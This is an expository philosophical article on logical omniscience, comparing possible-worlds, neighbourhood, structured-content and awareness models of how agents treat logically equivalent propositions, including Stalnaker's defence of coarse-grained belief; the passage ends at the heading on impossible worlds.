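# Logical omniscience and how artificial agents treat logically equivalent propositions

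## Logical equivalence and the problem of logical omniscience

Logical omniscience is a family of unrealistic properties that agents have in the standard mathematical models of knowledge and belief. An agent in such a model believes every truth of logic, however long or obscure, and every logical consequence of its other beliefs. If it believes a sentence, it also believes every logically equivalent sentence. Real people have none of these properties. Philosophers have worried about this mismatch since the early 1960s, and economists and computer scientists inherited the problem when they adopted the same models. The problem also arises for artificial agents, since a program can respond differently to two logically equivalent sentences.

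Two sentences are logically equivalent when logic alone guarantees that they have the same truth value. For example, "There aren't both a hen and a dog in the yard" is equivalent to "Either there's no hen in the yard or there's no dog in the yard", and almost anyone who accepts one will accept the other. Some equivalences in mathematics are harder to see. According to the Axiom of Choice, for any collection of non-empty sets there is a function that picks one member out of each. According to the Well-Ordering Theorem, every set has an ordering in which each non-empty subset has a first member. Many people find the axiom obvious, but the theorem is more surprising because it covers the real numbers, whose ordinary ordering by size has no such property. Yet each follows from the other, given the usual background axioms of set theory (ZF). In *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, Dogramaci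 (2018) thinks a rational person could have been more confident of one than of the other before anyone had proved this.

The example needs adjusting because the two statements are equivalent only given the axioms of ZF, which are not truths of logic. Any proof of the equivalence uses only finitely many of those axioms, however, so they can be added to each statement. "These axioms hold, and so does Choice" is then logically equivalent to "these axioms hold, and every set has a well-ordering". A sensible person who has not seen the proof may still accept the first and doubt the second.

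### Sentences, propositions and meanings

Equivalence in this sense is a relation between sentences. A sentence is a string of words, and the proposition it expresses is what a person believes when she believes the sentence is true. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiß" express the same proposition. Whether the two sentences about the yard also express the same proposition depends on what a proposition is, and philosophers disagree about that.

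A possible world is a complete, consistent way things could be, and the intension of a sentence is the set of possible worlds in which the sentence is true. The disagreement is about whether what people believe is only an intension. On the coarse-grained view of content, which has serious defenders, it is, so logically equivalent sentences have the same content and an agent who believes one also believes the other. Theories that can distinguish sentences with the same intension are called hyperintensional, a word that goes back to the philosopher Max Cresswell in 1975.

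Logical equivalence is easy to confuse with necessary equivalence and synonymy. Two sentences are necessarily equivalent when they are true in the same possible worlds, whatever the reason. *The Fundamental Problem of Logical Omniscience* (Hawke, Özgün and Berto, 2019) gives the example of "2+2=4" and "Equilateral triangles are equiangular". Both are true in every world, but showing this requires arithmetic and geometry. Two sentences are synonymous when they have the same meaning, even if logic alone cannot show that they do. "A vixen is in the yard" and "A female fox is in the yard" are synonymous, but recognizing this requires knowing what "vixen" means.

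Logically equivalent sentences can differ in meaning. Kubyshkina and Petrolo (2026), in *Ignorance with(out) Grasping*, adapt an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker about William III of England, who had views on whether England could avoid war with France but had no concept of nuclear war. Let p be "England can avoid war with France" and q be "England can avoid nuclear war with France". Then p is logically equivalent to "p, and either q or not q", because the added clause is always true. Only the longer sentence mentions nuclear war, and Kubyshkina and Petrolo conclude that the king could be ignorant of that sentence without being ignorant of p.

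### Why equivalent sentences get one verdict in the standard model

The standard models descend from *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), by the Finnish logician Jaakko Hintikka. He supposed that an attitude such as belief divides the possible worlds into those compatible with it and those that are not. An agent believes a sentence φ at a world w exactly when φ is true at every world compatible with what the agent believes at w. In symbols, where B stands for "the agent believes that" and R links w to each compatible world:

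w ⊨ Bφ if and only if w′ ⊨ φ for every w′ such that wRw′

Knowledge has a clause of the same form, with a relation of its own.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) works through a small case. Zoe can hear her yard but cannot see it. Hens in this yard always cluck and dogs never bark. Let p be "there is a hen in the yard" and q "there is a dog in the yard", which gives four possible worlds. Zoe hears clucking, so she can rule out the two worlds without a hen. The encyclopedia uses the model for knowledge, but it serves equally well for belief if the two remaining worlds are the ones compatible with what she believes. (The signs ¬, ∧ and ∨ stand for "not", "and" and "or".)

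| World | p (hen) | q (dog) | ¬(p∧q) | ¬p∨¬q | Compatible with Zoe's beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | true | true | false | false | yes |
| w2 | true | false | true | true | yes |
| w3 | false | true | true | true | no |
| w4 | false | false | true | true | no |

Zoe believes p, which is true in both rows marked "yes", and she has no opinion about q. She does not believe "not both a hen and a dog" or "no hen or no dog", because both are false at w1. If a neighbour she trusts tells her that the dog is at the vet, w1 drops out and she comes to believe both sentences at the same moment. No change in her information could make her believe one without the other, because their columns match in every row and the clause for belief takes only a sentence's column into account. She also believes "There is a hen or there isn't", whichever worlds remain, because it is true in all four rows.

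Two principles hold for every choice of R, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. An agent that believes φ and believes "if φ then ψ" also believes ψ, and an agent believes every logical truth. Changing R therefore doesn't avoid the problem, although it does produce stronger and weaker systems. For instance, if every world is compatible with itself, then whatever the agent knows is true.

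### The closure conditions

To say that belief is closed under some relation is to say that an agent who believes a sentence also believes whatever stands in that relation to it. Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, lists seven conditions of this general kind for knowledge. Four of them, restated for belief, matter most:

- **Belief in all logical truths.** If φ is a logical truth, the agent believes φ.
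- **Closure under entailment.** If the agent believes φ, and φ entails ψ, the agent believes ψ.
- **Closure under believed implication.** If the agent believes φ and also believes "if φ then ψ", the agent believes ψ.
- **Closure under equivalence.** If the agent believes φ, and φ is logically equivalent to ψ, the agent believes ψ.

Closure under entailment yields closure under equivalence, since equivalent sentences entail each other. Jago holds that it also yields the other closure conditions. But closure under entailment from single beliefs does not yield closure under believed implication, which requires an agent that believes φ and "if φ then ψ" to believe ψ, because neither belief entails ψ by itself. Consider a fair lottery with three tickets, one of which will win, and an agent that believes whatever it thinks more likely than not. It believes that ticket 1 will lose, which has a probability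 of two thirds. It also believes that if ticket 1 loses, ticket 3 wins, since this material conditional is false only if ticket 2 wins. But it does not believe that ticket 3 will win, which has a probability of one third. The agent's beliefs are still closed under entailment from any single belief, because a consequence is never less probable than the sentence that entails it. The Stanford Encyclopedia states a stronger condition, that an agent knows whatever follows from the things it knows taken together, and this does cover believed implication.

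Hintikka conceded in 1962 that people do not satisfy these conditions, since someone who knows that p may fail to see that q follows from it, and so may not know that q. He defended the logic by saying that it describes something slightly different from ordinary knowledge. If an argument that a person would accept leads from what he says he knows to q, it would be "indefensible" for him to keep saying that he does not know whether q.

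Jago shows that this test disagrees with the logic in both directions. Almost anyone will accept, with little or no argument, that nothing is red all over and green all over at once, yet Hintikka's logic does not imply that everyone knows it. And some of the inferences that the logic does license involve sentences too long for any physical being to parse, or steps that a logician of a rival school would reject. The test can be made to agree with the logic by asking only whether a proof exists, not what the person would accept. But "indefensible" then means only that q is provable from the premises, which nobody had disputed and which gives no reason to think that the person knows q.

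By 1975 Hintikka was treating logical omniscience as a conflict between four claims that cannot all be true: (1) people sometimes know a sentence without knowing its consequences; (2) an agent knows whatever is true in every world compatible with its knowledge; (3) logical truths are the sentences true in every possible world; and (4) every world compatible with an agent's knowledge is logically possible. He rejected the fourth claim and so admitted impossible worlds, where logical laws may fail.

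### Belief as a list of sets of worlds

Hintikka's models impose all four conditions together, which hides how they depend on one another. Neighbourhood semantics, a looser kind of model, separates them. It replaces R with a list N(w) of sets of worlds for each world w. The agent believes φ at w exactly when the truth set of φ, the set of worlds in the model at which φ is true, is on that list. *Closure Semantics for Weak Modal Logics* (2026) gives this definition for modal operators in general.

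In the earlier example of the four worlds of Zoe's yard, an agent whose list contains only {w1} believes p∧q, "there is a hen and there is a dog", because the truth set of that sentence is {w1}. But the agent does not believe p, "there is a hen", because the truth set of p is {w1, w2}, which is not on the list. It believes no logical truths either, since the set of all four worlds is also missing. It does believe every sentence logically equivalent to p∧q, such as "there is a dog and there is a hen" and "it is false that there is either no hen or no dog".

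Nobody proposes this as a portrait of a believer. Hawke and colleagues call a logic of belief built on bare sets of contents "objectionably weak" for just this reason. Its use is to show what each condition costs:

| Condition | What the list N(w) must satisfy |
|---|---|
| Belief in all logical truths | It contains the set of all worlds |
| Closure under entailment | If it contains a set, it contains every larger set that includes that one |
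| Closure under believed implication | If it contains X, and also the set of worlds that are outside X or inside Y, it contains Y |
| Closure under equivalence | Nothing |

Researchers using such models add the requirements one at a time. *Belief as Willingness to Bet* (2014) uses one property to ensure that the agent believes every logical truth and another to ensure that it believes what follows from its beliefs. *Notes on neighborhood semantics for logics of unknown truths and false beliefs* (2020) uses neighbourhood models to obtain logics weaker than any available in Hintikka's framework, but its basic rules still include one for exchanging equivalents.

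The last row of the table is why closure under equivalence can be called the weakest of the four. Closure under entailment implies it, and it implies none of the other three. (For example, closure under believed implication fails if the list contains the truth sets of p and "if p then q" but not that of q.) It is also the hardest to avoid. If a model represents beliefs as sets of possible worlds, equivalent sentences have the same set, so the agent believes both or neither. To separate them, a theory must use something besides possible worlds, such as impossible worlds or a record of which sentences the agent is aware of.

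### From equivalence back to omniscience

If an agent's beliefs are closed under logical equivalence, and it also believes the parts of any conjunction it believes, then it believes everything entailed by any single proposition it believes. Suppose that φ entails ψ and that the agent believes φ. Then φ is logically equivalent to φ ∧ ψ, so the agent also believes φ ∧ ψ, and therefore believes ψ.

1. φ is logically equivalent to φ∧ψ. Wherever φ∧ψ is true, φ is true. Wherever φ is true, ψ is true as well, because φ entails it, and so φ∧ψ is true.
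2. By closure under equivalence, the agent believes φ∧ψ.
3. The agent believes the parts of the conjunctions it believes, so it believes ψ.

This is closure under entailment, and it follows from two assumptions that each look harmless on their own. Hawke and colleagues use an example to show how much it demands. If 113 guests attended a ball, then the number of guests was prime. If arithmetic counts as part of the background, "113 guests attended" is equivalent to "113 guests attended and the number of guests was prime". On this view, someone who has counted the guests therefore believes that the number was prime, even if they never checked whether 113 is prime.

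The assumption about conjunctions is hard to reject. Someone who knows that Jones and Smith are both late knows that Jones is late, and Hawke and colleagues argue that she needs no inference to know this, because knowing that Jones is late is part of knowing that both are. The neighbourhood agent in the hen and dog example escaped closure under entailment only by violating this assumption. So anyone who thinks that people can believe something without believing everything it entails has strong reason to reject closure under equivalence too, at least for the kind of belief that people actually hold.

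The derivation shows only that the agent believes the consequences of each individual belief, not that it combines two beliefs. For example, the lottery agent satisfies both assumptions but does not believe that ticket 3 will win.

All logical truths are true in every possible world, so any two are equivalent. An agent that believes "there is a hen or there isn't" therefore believes every logical truth, including those that would take a thousand pages to write out. This step needs no assumption about conjunctions. If we also assume that an agent who believes a conjunction believes each conjunct, the agent need not start from a logical truth. Any belief φ is equivalent to the conjunction of φ with a logical truth, so an agent with any belief at all believes every logical truth. On this account, William III believed that England either could or could not avoid nuclear war with France, although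 nuclear weapons did not yet exist.

Contradictions are also logically equivalent to one another, since none is true in any possible world. A contradiction joined to any other sentence is still a contradiction, so in these models an agent that believes one contradiction believes its conjunction with every sentence. If the agent believes each part of any conjunction it believes, then it believes everything. Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in 1902 in the axioms on which Gottlob Frege had built his theory of arithmetic. If Frege had believed the conjunction of those axioms in the sense of these models, he would have believed every sentence.

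### Same belief, same credence, same answer

So far belief has been treated as yes or no, but many theories use credences, which are degrees of belief from 0 to 1, and require a rational agent's credences to obey the laws of probability. Dogramaci's statement of those laws includes the axioms that every logical truth has probability 1 and that, when two sentences logically exclude each other, the probability of "one or the other" is the sum of their probabilities. These axioms imply that logically equivalent sentences have equal probability. If φ and ψ are equivalent, then φ and ¬ψ exclude each other, and "φ or ¬ψ" is a logical truth, so the probabilities of φ and ¬ψ add up to 1. The probabilities of ψ and ¬ψ also add up to 1, so φ and ψ have the same probability. A mathematician who is surer of Choice than of the well-ordering statement, each with its background axioms attached, therefore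 violates the laws of probability.

Requiring an agent to have equal credence in two logically equivalent statements is stricter than requiring it to believe both or neither. A mathematician with a credence of 0.99 in one and 0.95 in the other may well count as believing both. But equal credences guarantee that an agent believes both or neither only if belief depends only on credence.

An observer can see only what an agent answers or does, not its beliefs or credences. An agent has logical invariance when it gives the same answer to logically equivalent inputs. It can lack this invariance even when its belief stays the same. For example, Zoe may be sure that there is a hen in the yard and still say "yes" when someone asks her whether it is untrue that the yard is not without a hen, because she has lost count of the negatives. An agent can also have logical invariance without having beliefs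 about what it is asked, as with a machine that prints "yes" in reply to every question.

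## The case for belief that ignores phrasing

In *Inquiry* (1984), a book about how agents acquire and change beliefs, Robert Stalnaker defends closure under equivalence as a real feature of belief, rather than a defect to tolerate because possible worlds make the mathematics easy. He holds that belief is indifferent to phrasing because of the purposes for which people attribute beliefs.

### What beliefs explain

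His argument has four steps:

1. People attribute beliefs to an agent to explain what it does, and to say what information its internal state carries about its surroundings.
2. Both of these are relations between the agent and ways the world could be.
3. Logically equivalent sentences are true in exactly the same possible worlds, so they describe the world in the same way.
4. Equivalent sentences therefore give one content, and an agent that believes one of them believes the other.

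The first two steps rest on a two-part account of belief that Soysal gives in *A Metalinguistic and Computational Approach to the Problem of Mathematical Omniscience*. An agent believes that p when it meets a causal condition and a pragmatic one. The causal condition is that the agent is in a state that would carry the information that p in normal conditions, meaning that in those conditions it would be in that state only if p were true. The pragmatic condition is that the agent is disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy its desires if p and its other beliefs were true. Beliefs can be false because conditions are not always normal. For example, if a neighbour plays a recording of clucking, Zoe falsely believes that there is a hen in her yard.

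Suppose Zoe wants to keep hens and dogs apart, and she believes that there aren't both a hen and a dog in the yard. She leaves the gate between the yard's two halves open. That suits her desires in all of the four worlds in the earlier table except w1, where both animals are present. If we redescribe her belief as "either there's no hen or there's no dog", it is true in the same three worlds, so any action that makes sense under one description makes sense under the other. The causal condition doesn't distinguish the two descriptions either, since a state that occurs only when one is true occurs only when the other is.

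The causal account also implies that belief is closed under entailment, not just equivalence, because if p entails q, a state that occurs only when p is true also occurs only when q is true. Bjerring and Tang (2023) conclude in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience* that, on this account, every agent is logically omniscient and none ever believes anything impossible. So Stalnaker cannot treat omniscience as an accident of Hintikka's mathematics, since it follows from Stalnaker's own view of what a belief is.

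The third step follows from the definition of equivalence, but the fourth does not follow from the earlier steps. Soysal reports that Stalnaker conceded in 2010 that his account of belief does not entail that contents are sets of worlds. The earlier steps show at most that equivalent sentences play the same role in explaining action. Someone could accept this and still hold that beliefs have a finer structure that explanations of action do not use. Stalnaker can reply by appealing to simplicity, since there is little reason for a theory to include a distinction that explains nothing.

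But the distinction probably does explain something. Speaking is an action, and Stalnaker counts assertions and answers to questions among the behaviour that beliefs explain. A mathematician who says "yes" to the Axiom of Choice and "I'm not sure" to the Well-Ordering Theorem has done two different things. If the two statements have the same content, something other than their content must explain the difference.

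### Agents without language

The argument is most persuasive for agents without language. In *The Problem of Deduction*, a chapter from the same book, Stalnaker (2012) explains inquiry by the same pattern of belief and desire that explains the unreflective behaviour of dogs and children. A dog that waits by the front door at five o'clock expects its owner to come in. Its behaviour fits the belief that the owner will come through the door and the belief that it is false that the owner won't equally well, and it would be odd to look for a further fact about the dog that favours one. If phrasing is part of every belief, either there is such a fact or dogs have no beliefs.

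The example of William III and nuclear war also comes from *Inquiry*. Hoek uses it against closure in *Minimal Rationality and the Web of Questions*, since intuitively the king had no belief about a kind of war he could not conceive of. The case is less clear if beliefs are what explain conduct. Every world where the king could avoid war altogether is a world where he could avoid nuclear war, so any policy that suited his aims in a world of the first kind also suited them in a world of the second. He never acted as if an unavoidable nuclear war were possible. On this reading, he believed he could avoid nuclear war and lacked only the means to ask himself whether he could. But that lack is still a fact about his mind, and a set of worlds doesn't represent it.

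### Belief as a sentence kept in memory

Stalnaker calls his approach to mental representation "pragmatic" and contrasts it with a "linguistic" one, which starts from language. The simplest linguistic theory is the sentence-storage model, which holds that believing something means storing a sentence in memory, as a database stores an entry. This model avoids logical omniscience because a memory can hold the Axiom of Choice without holding the equivalent Well-Ordering Theorem. Similarly, William III had no beliefs about nuclear war on this model, because his memory held no sentence about it.

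In his 1991 paper *The Problem of Logical Omniscience, I*, Stalnaker objects that what matters is whether an agent can access information when it has a use for it, not whether the agent has stored it. An agent can often access information that it never stored. In Hoek's everyday example, a man who thinks it is 8:30 pm also believes that it isn't 4:30 pm, that it is evening, and that it is not yet nine o'clock, though he has probably never put any of these into words.

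Storing information doesn't guarantee access to it either. Someone who knows a long poem by heart may have to recite the whole thing to find out whether it contains the word "harbour". When an answer is needed quickly, taking ten minutes to find a stored sentence is no better than taking ten minutes to derive an unstored one.

A defender of the storage model can widen it to include whatever follows from the stored sentences by easy steps, but must then explain which steps are easy. Hoek argues that rules about the form of sentences give no principled answer. They leave it open whether "q or p" follows directly from "p or q", and they are badly suited to the step from "It's 8:30 pm" to "It's evening", because the two sentences share no useful form. So the storage model needs a theory of access, which the coarse-grained view also lacks.

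The model also draws too many distinctions. It treats "There is a hen and there is a dog" and "There is a dog and there is a hen" as separate entries in a list, but few people would say that Zoe gains a second belief by storing both. Soysal notes a similar complaint that theories that build grammatical structure into content can assign different propositions to sentences that seem to mean the same thing.

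### Four reasons for idealizing

Everyone agrees that people sometimes fail to notice when two propositions are logically equivalent. A common response is that the possible-worlds model is an idealization whose agents reason better than we do. Stalnaker's 1991 paper considers four reasons for idealizing in this way.

One purpose of idealization is to isolate an underlying mechanism. Physicists ignore friction to study forces that act on a sliding block whether or not there is friction. For the comparison to work, believers would need some process that tends towards complete deduction and that only interference holds back. It is hard to say what that process would be. Limits of time and memory are not separate from reasoning in the way that friction is separate from gravity, because agents reason over time and with limited memory.

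A theorist may also idealize just to keep things simple. Jago accepts that Hintikka's logic has applications where this does no harm. An economist who studies how traders react to a change in interest rates can safely assume that all of them see that "rates rose and inflation fell" is equivalent to "inflation fell and rates rose". Stalnaker answers that the simplification distorts every situation in which an agent reasons, because a deductively omniscient agent would have no need to reason. In Hoek's examples, such an agent would never buy a calculator and would know how to solve a scrambled Rubik's cube after one look. A model of this kind can't describe a student working through an exam or a committee deliberating about what its own rules require.

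The third reason is that omniscience is a norm, which people should meet even if they don't. Hintikka defended it this way when he appealed to what is "indefensible". Jago cites the philosopher Roderick Chisholm's complaint that Hintikka put the fault in the wrong place. If a man has not drawn the consequences of what he knows, we may criticize him for neglecting them, but the statement that he doesn't know them may be perfectly true. The standard is also too demanding for people. Most consequences of anyone's beliefs are worthless to them, and a person who spent the afternoon deriving sentences like "there is a hen or there is a hen" would be reasoning badly. The weaker idea that an agent has made a mistake if it accepts one sentence and rejects an equivalent one has some merit. It gives the agent a reason to correct a mismatch once it is discovered, but it doesn't support a model in which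 no mismatch ever occurs.

The remaining reason is that theorists have no better account of belief. This is more an admission than a justification, and it suggests that the trouble lies in the ordinary notion of belief, which theorists don't yet understand well enough to model without idealizing. Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience*, similarly thinks the central issue is how agents store and retrieve information and how this affects their choices, and he complains that discussions of the problem often ignore it. The standard model may still describe something real. Jago mentions that it can be read as a theory of implicit knowledge, which covers whatever follows from an agent's information. But he adds, following the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, that this leaves us without a logic of explicit knowledge.

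### Ignorance of what a sentence says

Stalnaker's defence is more ambitious than any of these because it tries to explain the mathematician's two answers while maintaining that the content is the same. He says that when someone seems not to know a necessary truth, or not to see that two sentences are equivalent, they don't know what the sentences express. This is called the metalinguistic defence because it treats the missing knowledge as knowledge about language.

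Soysal states the defence in terms of possible worlds. There is only one necessary proposition, the set of all worlds, and everybody believes it. But the string "5,801 is prime" expresses that proposition only contingently, since people could have used the symbols differently. Someone who wonders whether 5,801 is prime is therefore undecided between worlds where the string expresses the necessary proposition and worlds where it expresses something else. Each mathematical sentence gives a different fact of this kind to be ignorant of, so the defence can distinguish as many cases of mathematical ignorance as there are mathematical sentences, using only possible worlds.

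Some cases fit this view very well. When Zoe loses count of the negatives in a neighbour's question about the hen, she knows how things stand in her yard but is confused about which situation the question describes. Schwarz says he might say "I don't know if it's warmer than 50 degrees Fahrenheit" while walking about in a T-shirt, fully confident that it is warmer than 10 degrees Celsius. The two temperatures are the same, but he doesn't know how the Fahrenheit scale works. He treats a mathematical case the same way. Someone may say he doesn't know whether a dodecahedron has 12 faces, which is a necessary truth, because he doesn't know the word "dodecahedron".

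These cases also show that a report of ignorance is weaker evidence than it seems. "He doesn't know that it's warmer than 50 degrees Fahrenheit" sounds like a statement about his view of the weather, but it can be true even when that view is correct. This matters for the derivation of closure under entailment from equivalence and conjunction, which Scott Soames used against coarse-grained content in 1987. His argument also assumed that a belief report relates a person to the content of the sentence that follows "that". Speaks (2007), in *Stalnaker's theory of belief ascriptions*, says that Stalnaker's main response is to reject this assumption. On Stalnaker's view, "she believes that 5,801 is prime" sometimes reports a belief about the truth of the sentence "5,801 is prime".

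Speaks thinks this doesn't help much, because people who don't know that a theorem is true often know what it means. He uses Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole number raised to a power greater than two is the sum of two other positive whole numbers raised to that power. Suppose a student understands this sentence and so believes it means that no such numbers exist. The theorem is a necessary truth, so the sentence is true in every world where it means that. If the student's beliefs are closed under entailment, she therefore believes that the sentence is true. But the lack of that belief was supposed to explain her ignorance.

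Soysal attributes other versions of this objection to Hartry Field and Timothy Williamson, and she reports how Stalnaker and Jason Stanley answer it. They deny that the student has the belief about meaning from which the argument starts. They say that at best she believes that a longer sentence is true, one that quotes Fermat's sentence and then gives its meaning. This blocks the argument, but it leaves out some of what the student knows. One can know that such a sentence is true without understanding the quoted words, as someone who knows no Finnish can with a Finnish sentence. The student can also test Fermat's claim on small numbers and would recognize a counterexample if shown one.

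Soysal suggests a better account of the mathematician's understanding, which goes back to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, though she does not rely on it in her own argument. Understanding mathematical words means knowing the basic principles that fix their meaning, and being ignorant of a theorem means not knowing whether a sentence follows from those principles. On this view it is no longer strange to say that a mathematician searching for a proof is investigating language. But the view makes another objection more pressing, which Stalnaker raises against himself in *Inquiry*. According to Bjerring and Tang, Stalnaker credits versions of this objection to Lawrence Powers, Saul Kripke and Field.

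A logician who knows the axioms and rules of a formal system knows that each axiom sentence expresses a necessary truth, and that the rules, applied to sentences that express necessary truths, always yield more such sentences. Both are contingent facts about symbols, so the metalinguistic defence allows that she has really learned them. It is a necessary truth that any given theorem is derivable from the axioms, so on the coarse-grained view she already believes that too. What she knows entails that the theorem sentence expresses a necessary truth. If her knowledge is closed under entailment, she therefore knows this of every theorem, however remote. Stalnaker agrees that of course she does not. He replies that her knowledge may lie in separate belief states that she has not put together, but Bjerring and Tang argue that the same problem arises within any single state that contains the axioms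 and the rules.

So the metalinguistic defence cannot stand by itself. It moves ignorance from numbers to sentences, and facts about sentences have consequences too.

### When nothing about words is missing

Schwarz gives a case where the appeal to words seems wrong from the start. A whole number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is. He explained to his ten-year-old daughter why this holds for two-digit numbers. A number with digits a and b is 10a + b, which equals 9a + (a + b). Since 9a is always divisible by 3, 10a + b leaves the same remainder as a + b when divided by 3. For 57 this gives 45 + 12, and 12 is divisible by 3, so 57 is too.

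The girl gained something new from the lesson, but at no point could she have said "oh, I didn't know that". She already knew how to read a two-digit number, that ten of something is nine of it plus one more, and that multiples of 9 are multiples of 3. Schwarz insists that the same holds if we reinterpret each step as a claim about words. A defender of Stalnaker can correctly reply that before the lesson she did not know that the sentence stating the rule was true. But she already knew everything from which its truth follows, including the facts about words, so her ignorance of that sentence's truth also needs explaining.

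Schwarz gives a chess example that doesn't depend on language. He imagines making a move that lets his opponent checkmate him in two. A friend could explain afterwards that the opponent can bring a bishop to a certain square, leaving Schwarz only two replies, each of which allows mate. Schwarz already knew that the bishop could go there, and he would have agreed to each of the other steps. He understood all the words and knew all the facts about the board. He calls the problem "one of access, not ignorance". This fits the coarse-grained account of what information he had, but it counts against the pragmatic half of Stalnaker's account of belief. If he believed that the move allowed mate, he should have been disposed to act in ways that serve his desires in a world where it does, and a player who wants to win would have made a different move.

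Bjerring and Tang summarize a related difficulty that Field raises about beliefs that cannot be true. Someone with no mathematical training may believe that a 60-degree angle can be trisected with only a compass and an unmarked ruler. Someone else may believe that a particular map needs more than four colours. Both beliefs are false in every possible world, so on the coarse-grained view they have the same content, the empty set of worlds. Yet they lead to different actions, since the first person gets out a compass and the second gets out coloured pencils. Field doubts that different attitudes to sentences can plausibly explain this difference, and he finds an appeal to separate compartments of belief not much more promising.

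A follower of Stalnaker could look for related contingent beliefs. The first person expects that if she follows a certain procedure, her protractor will show three angles of 20 degrees, and the second expects to run out of colours before he finishes the map. These expectations differ in content and partly explain what each person does. But if we ask the first person why she expects this result, she will say that the procedure trisects the angle.

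## Theories on which belief can separate equivalent propositions

A theory that lets someone believe one sentence but not an equivalent one must use something besides possible worlds. The main candidates are the sentence's structure, its topic, a record of what the agent is aware of, and worlds where logic fails. Much of this work is about knowledge, but its clauses also work for belief if we drop the requirement that whatever an agent knows is true.

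Five pairs of equivalent sentences show how finely each theory distinguishes propositions. As before, p is "there is a hen in the yard" and q is "there is a dog in the yard". The conditional p→q is material, so it is short for ¬p∨q.

| Pair | Sentences | In English |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering | p∧q and q∧p | "There is a hen and a dog"; "There is a dog and a hen" |
| Double negation | p and ¬¬p | "There is a hen"; "It is not true that there is no hen" |
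| Contraposition | p→q and ¬q→¬p | "If there is a hen, there is a dog"; "If there is no dog, there is no hen" |
| Added tautology | p and p∧(q∨¬q) | "There is a hen"; "There is a hen, and there either is or isn't a dog" |
| Case split | p and (p∧q)∨(p∧¬q) | "There is a hen"; "There is a hen and a dog, or a hen and no dog" |

A theory merges a pair if an agent must believe both sentences or neither, and separates it if an agent can believe one without the other. Hintikka's semantics merges all five pairs because the sentences in each pair are true at the same worlds. In the table of four worlds for Zoe's yard, p∧q and q∧p are true only at w1, and both conditionals are true at w1, w3 and w4. The remaining sentences, p, ¬¬p, p∧(q∨¬q) and (p∧q)∨(p∧¬q), are true only at w1 and w2.

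### Structured content

The sentence-storage model separates equivalent sentences easily, but it ties belief to a particular language. Theories of structured content avoid this. On these theories, a sentence's content is built from the contents of its words, arranged roughly as the grammar arranges the words, so "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiß" have the same structured content. Max Cresswell developed one such theory in *Structured Meanings* (1985). Scott Soames, who argued against coarse-grained content in 1987, defended another, in which the parts are objects, properties and logical operations.

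Let [φ] be the structured content of φ. The content of a negation [¬φ] is the list ⟨NOT, [φ]⟩, and the content of a conjunction [φ∧ψ] is the list ⟨AND, [φ], [ψ]⟩. If C(w) is the set of contents that the agent accepts at w, the clause for belief is:

w ⊨ Bφ if and only if [φ] is in C(w)

Suppose Zoe accepts only ⟨AND, [p], [q]⟩. She believes p∧q, but she doesn't believe q∧p, because ⟨AND, [q], [p]⟩ has the same parts in a different order. The sentences in each of the other pairs also differ in content. The content of ¬¬p has two occurrences of NOT that the content of p lacks, and the longer sentences in the last two pairs have a part about dogs. If C(w) can be any set, it can include the content of one sentence in each pair and leave out the content of the other.

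The main objection to this model is that it allows too much freedom, since Zoe can believe p∧q without believing p. Hawke and colleagues raise the problem for theories that represent knowledge as a set of sentences. If any set is allowed, knowing one thing never guarantees knowing another. If only some sets are allowed, the restriction either looks arbitrary or abandons the idea that knowledge is as fine-grained as language.

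A defender of structured content can reply that the structure itself motivates a restriction. The content of p is part of the content of p∧q, so it is natural to require anyone who accepts p∧q to accept p. But [p] is also part of [¬p], and believing that there is no hen doesn't involve believing that there is one. The requirement must therefore also depend on what AND means. The meaning of AND also gives a reason to ignore the order of the conjuncts, so a theorist can replace the ordered list with an unordered pair. That merges reorderings but leaves the other four pairs separate. One could merge double negations too, but the notion of structure doesn't settle where to stop. Cresswell's solution was to let the meaning of "that" in a belief report depend on more or less of the structure, which moves the question from the theory of content to the meaning of the report.

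### Awareness

The computer scientist Hector Levesque distinguished implicit from explicit belief in a formal logic in 1984. Four years later Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern proposed a simple way to model the difference. They kept Hintikka's worlds and added, for each world w, a set A(w) of sentences that the agent is aware of. Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, explain the idea behind this as the requirement that an agent be aware of a concept before she can know anything about it. An agent implicitly believes whatever is true at every world compatible with its beliefs. For explicit belief there are two conditions:

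w ⊨ Bφ if and only if w′ ⊨ φ for every w′ such that wRw′, and φ is in A(w)

After Zoe hears the clucking, w1 and w2 are compatible with her beliefs. If A(w) contains only p, she implicitly believes p, ¬¬p, p∧(q∨¬q) and (p∧q)∨(p∧¬q), since all four are true at both worlds, but she explicitly believes only p. Awareness separates the reordered conjunctions if w1 is the only compatible world and A(w) contains p∧q but not q∧p. It separates the conditionals if the compatible worlds are w1, w3 and w4 and A(w) contains only p→q. Awareness can therefore separate all five pairs when A(w) is unrestricted.

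It is hard to imagine a person who is aware that there may be a hen and a dog but unaware that there may be a dog and a hen. A more natural version makes an agent aware of a sentence exactly when it is aware of every atomic sentence in it. The two sentences in each of the first three pairs contain the same atomic sentences, so this version does not separate them. It does separate p from the two longer sentences containing q whenever the agent is aware of p but not of q.

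Hawke and colleagues object that the division into explicit and implicit knowledge is wrong about both kinds. They think explicit knowledge follows more logical rules than the unrestricted theory requires. For example, nobody can know that Jones is horrendously late without knowing that Jones is late. Inference wouldn't explain this, because people can fail to make inferences. A defender could require that anyone who is aware of a sentence also be aware of the shorter sentences inside it, which guarantees that whoever believes p∧q believes p. This doesn't obviously help with Jones, since "Jones is late" is not a sentence inside "Jones is horrendously late". The defender would have to analyse the longer sentence as a conjunction.

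They object to the common reading of implicit knowledge as what an agent could come to know by reasoning. They describe a student, Beth, who knows Theorem 1 because a reliable tutor told her. She also believes Theorem 2 because of a professor who is usually right but is mistaken this time. Beth then proves that the two theorems are inconsistent. What she knows now entails that Theorem 2 is false, so she implicitly knows that it is. But she has good reason to trust the professor as well as the tutor, so she stops believing Theorem 1. By reasoning well, she has lost her knowledge of Theorem 1 without coming to know that Theorem 2 is false. Implicit knowledge can still be a useful measure of the information an agent holds, but Beth's case shows that it is a poor predictor of what she will conclude by reasoning.

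### Impossible worlds

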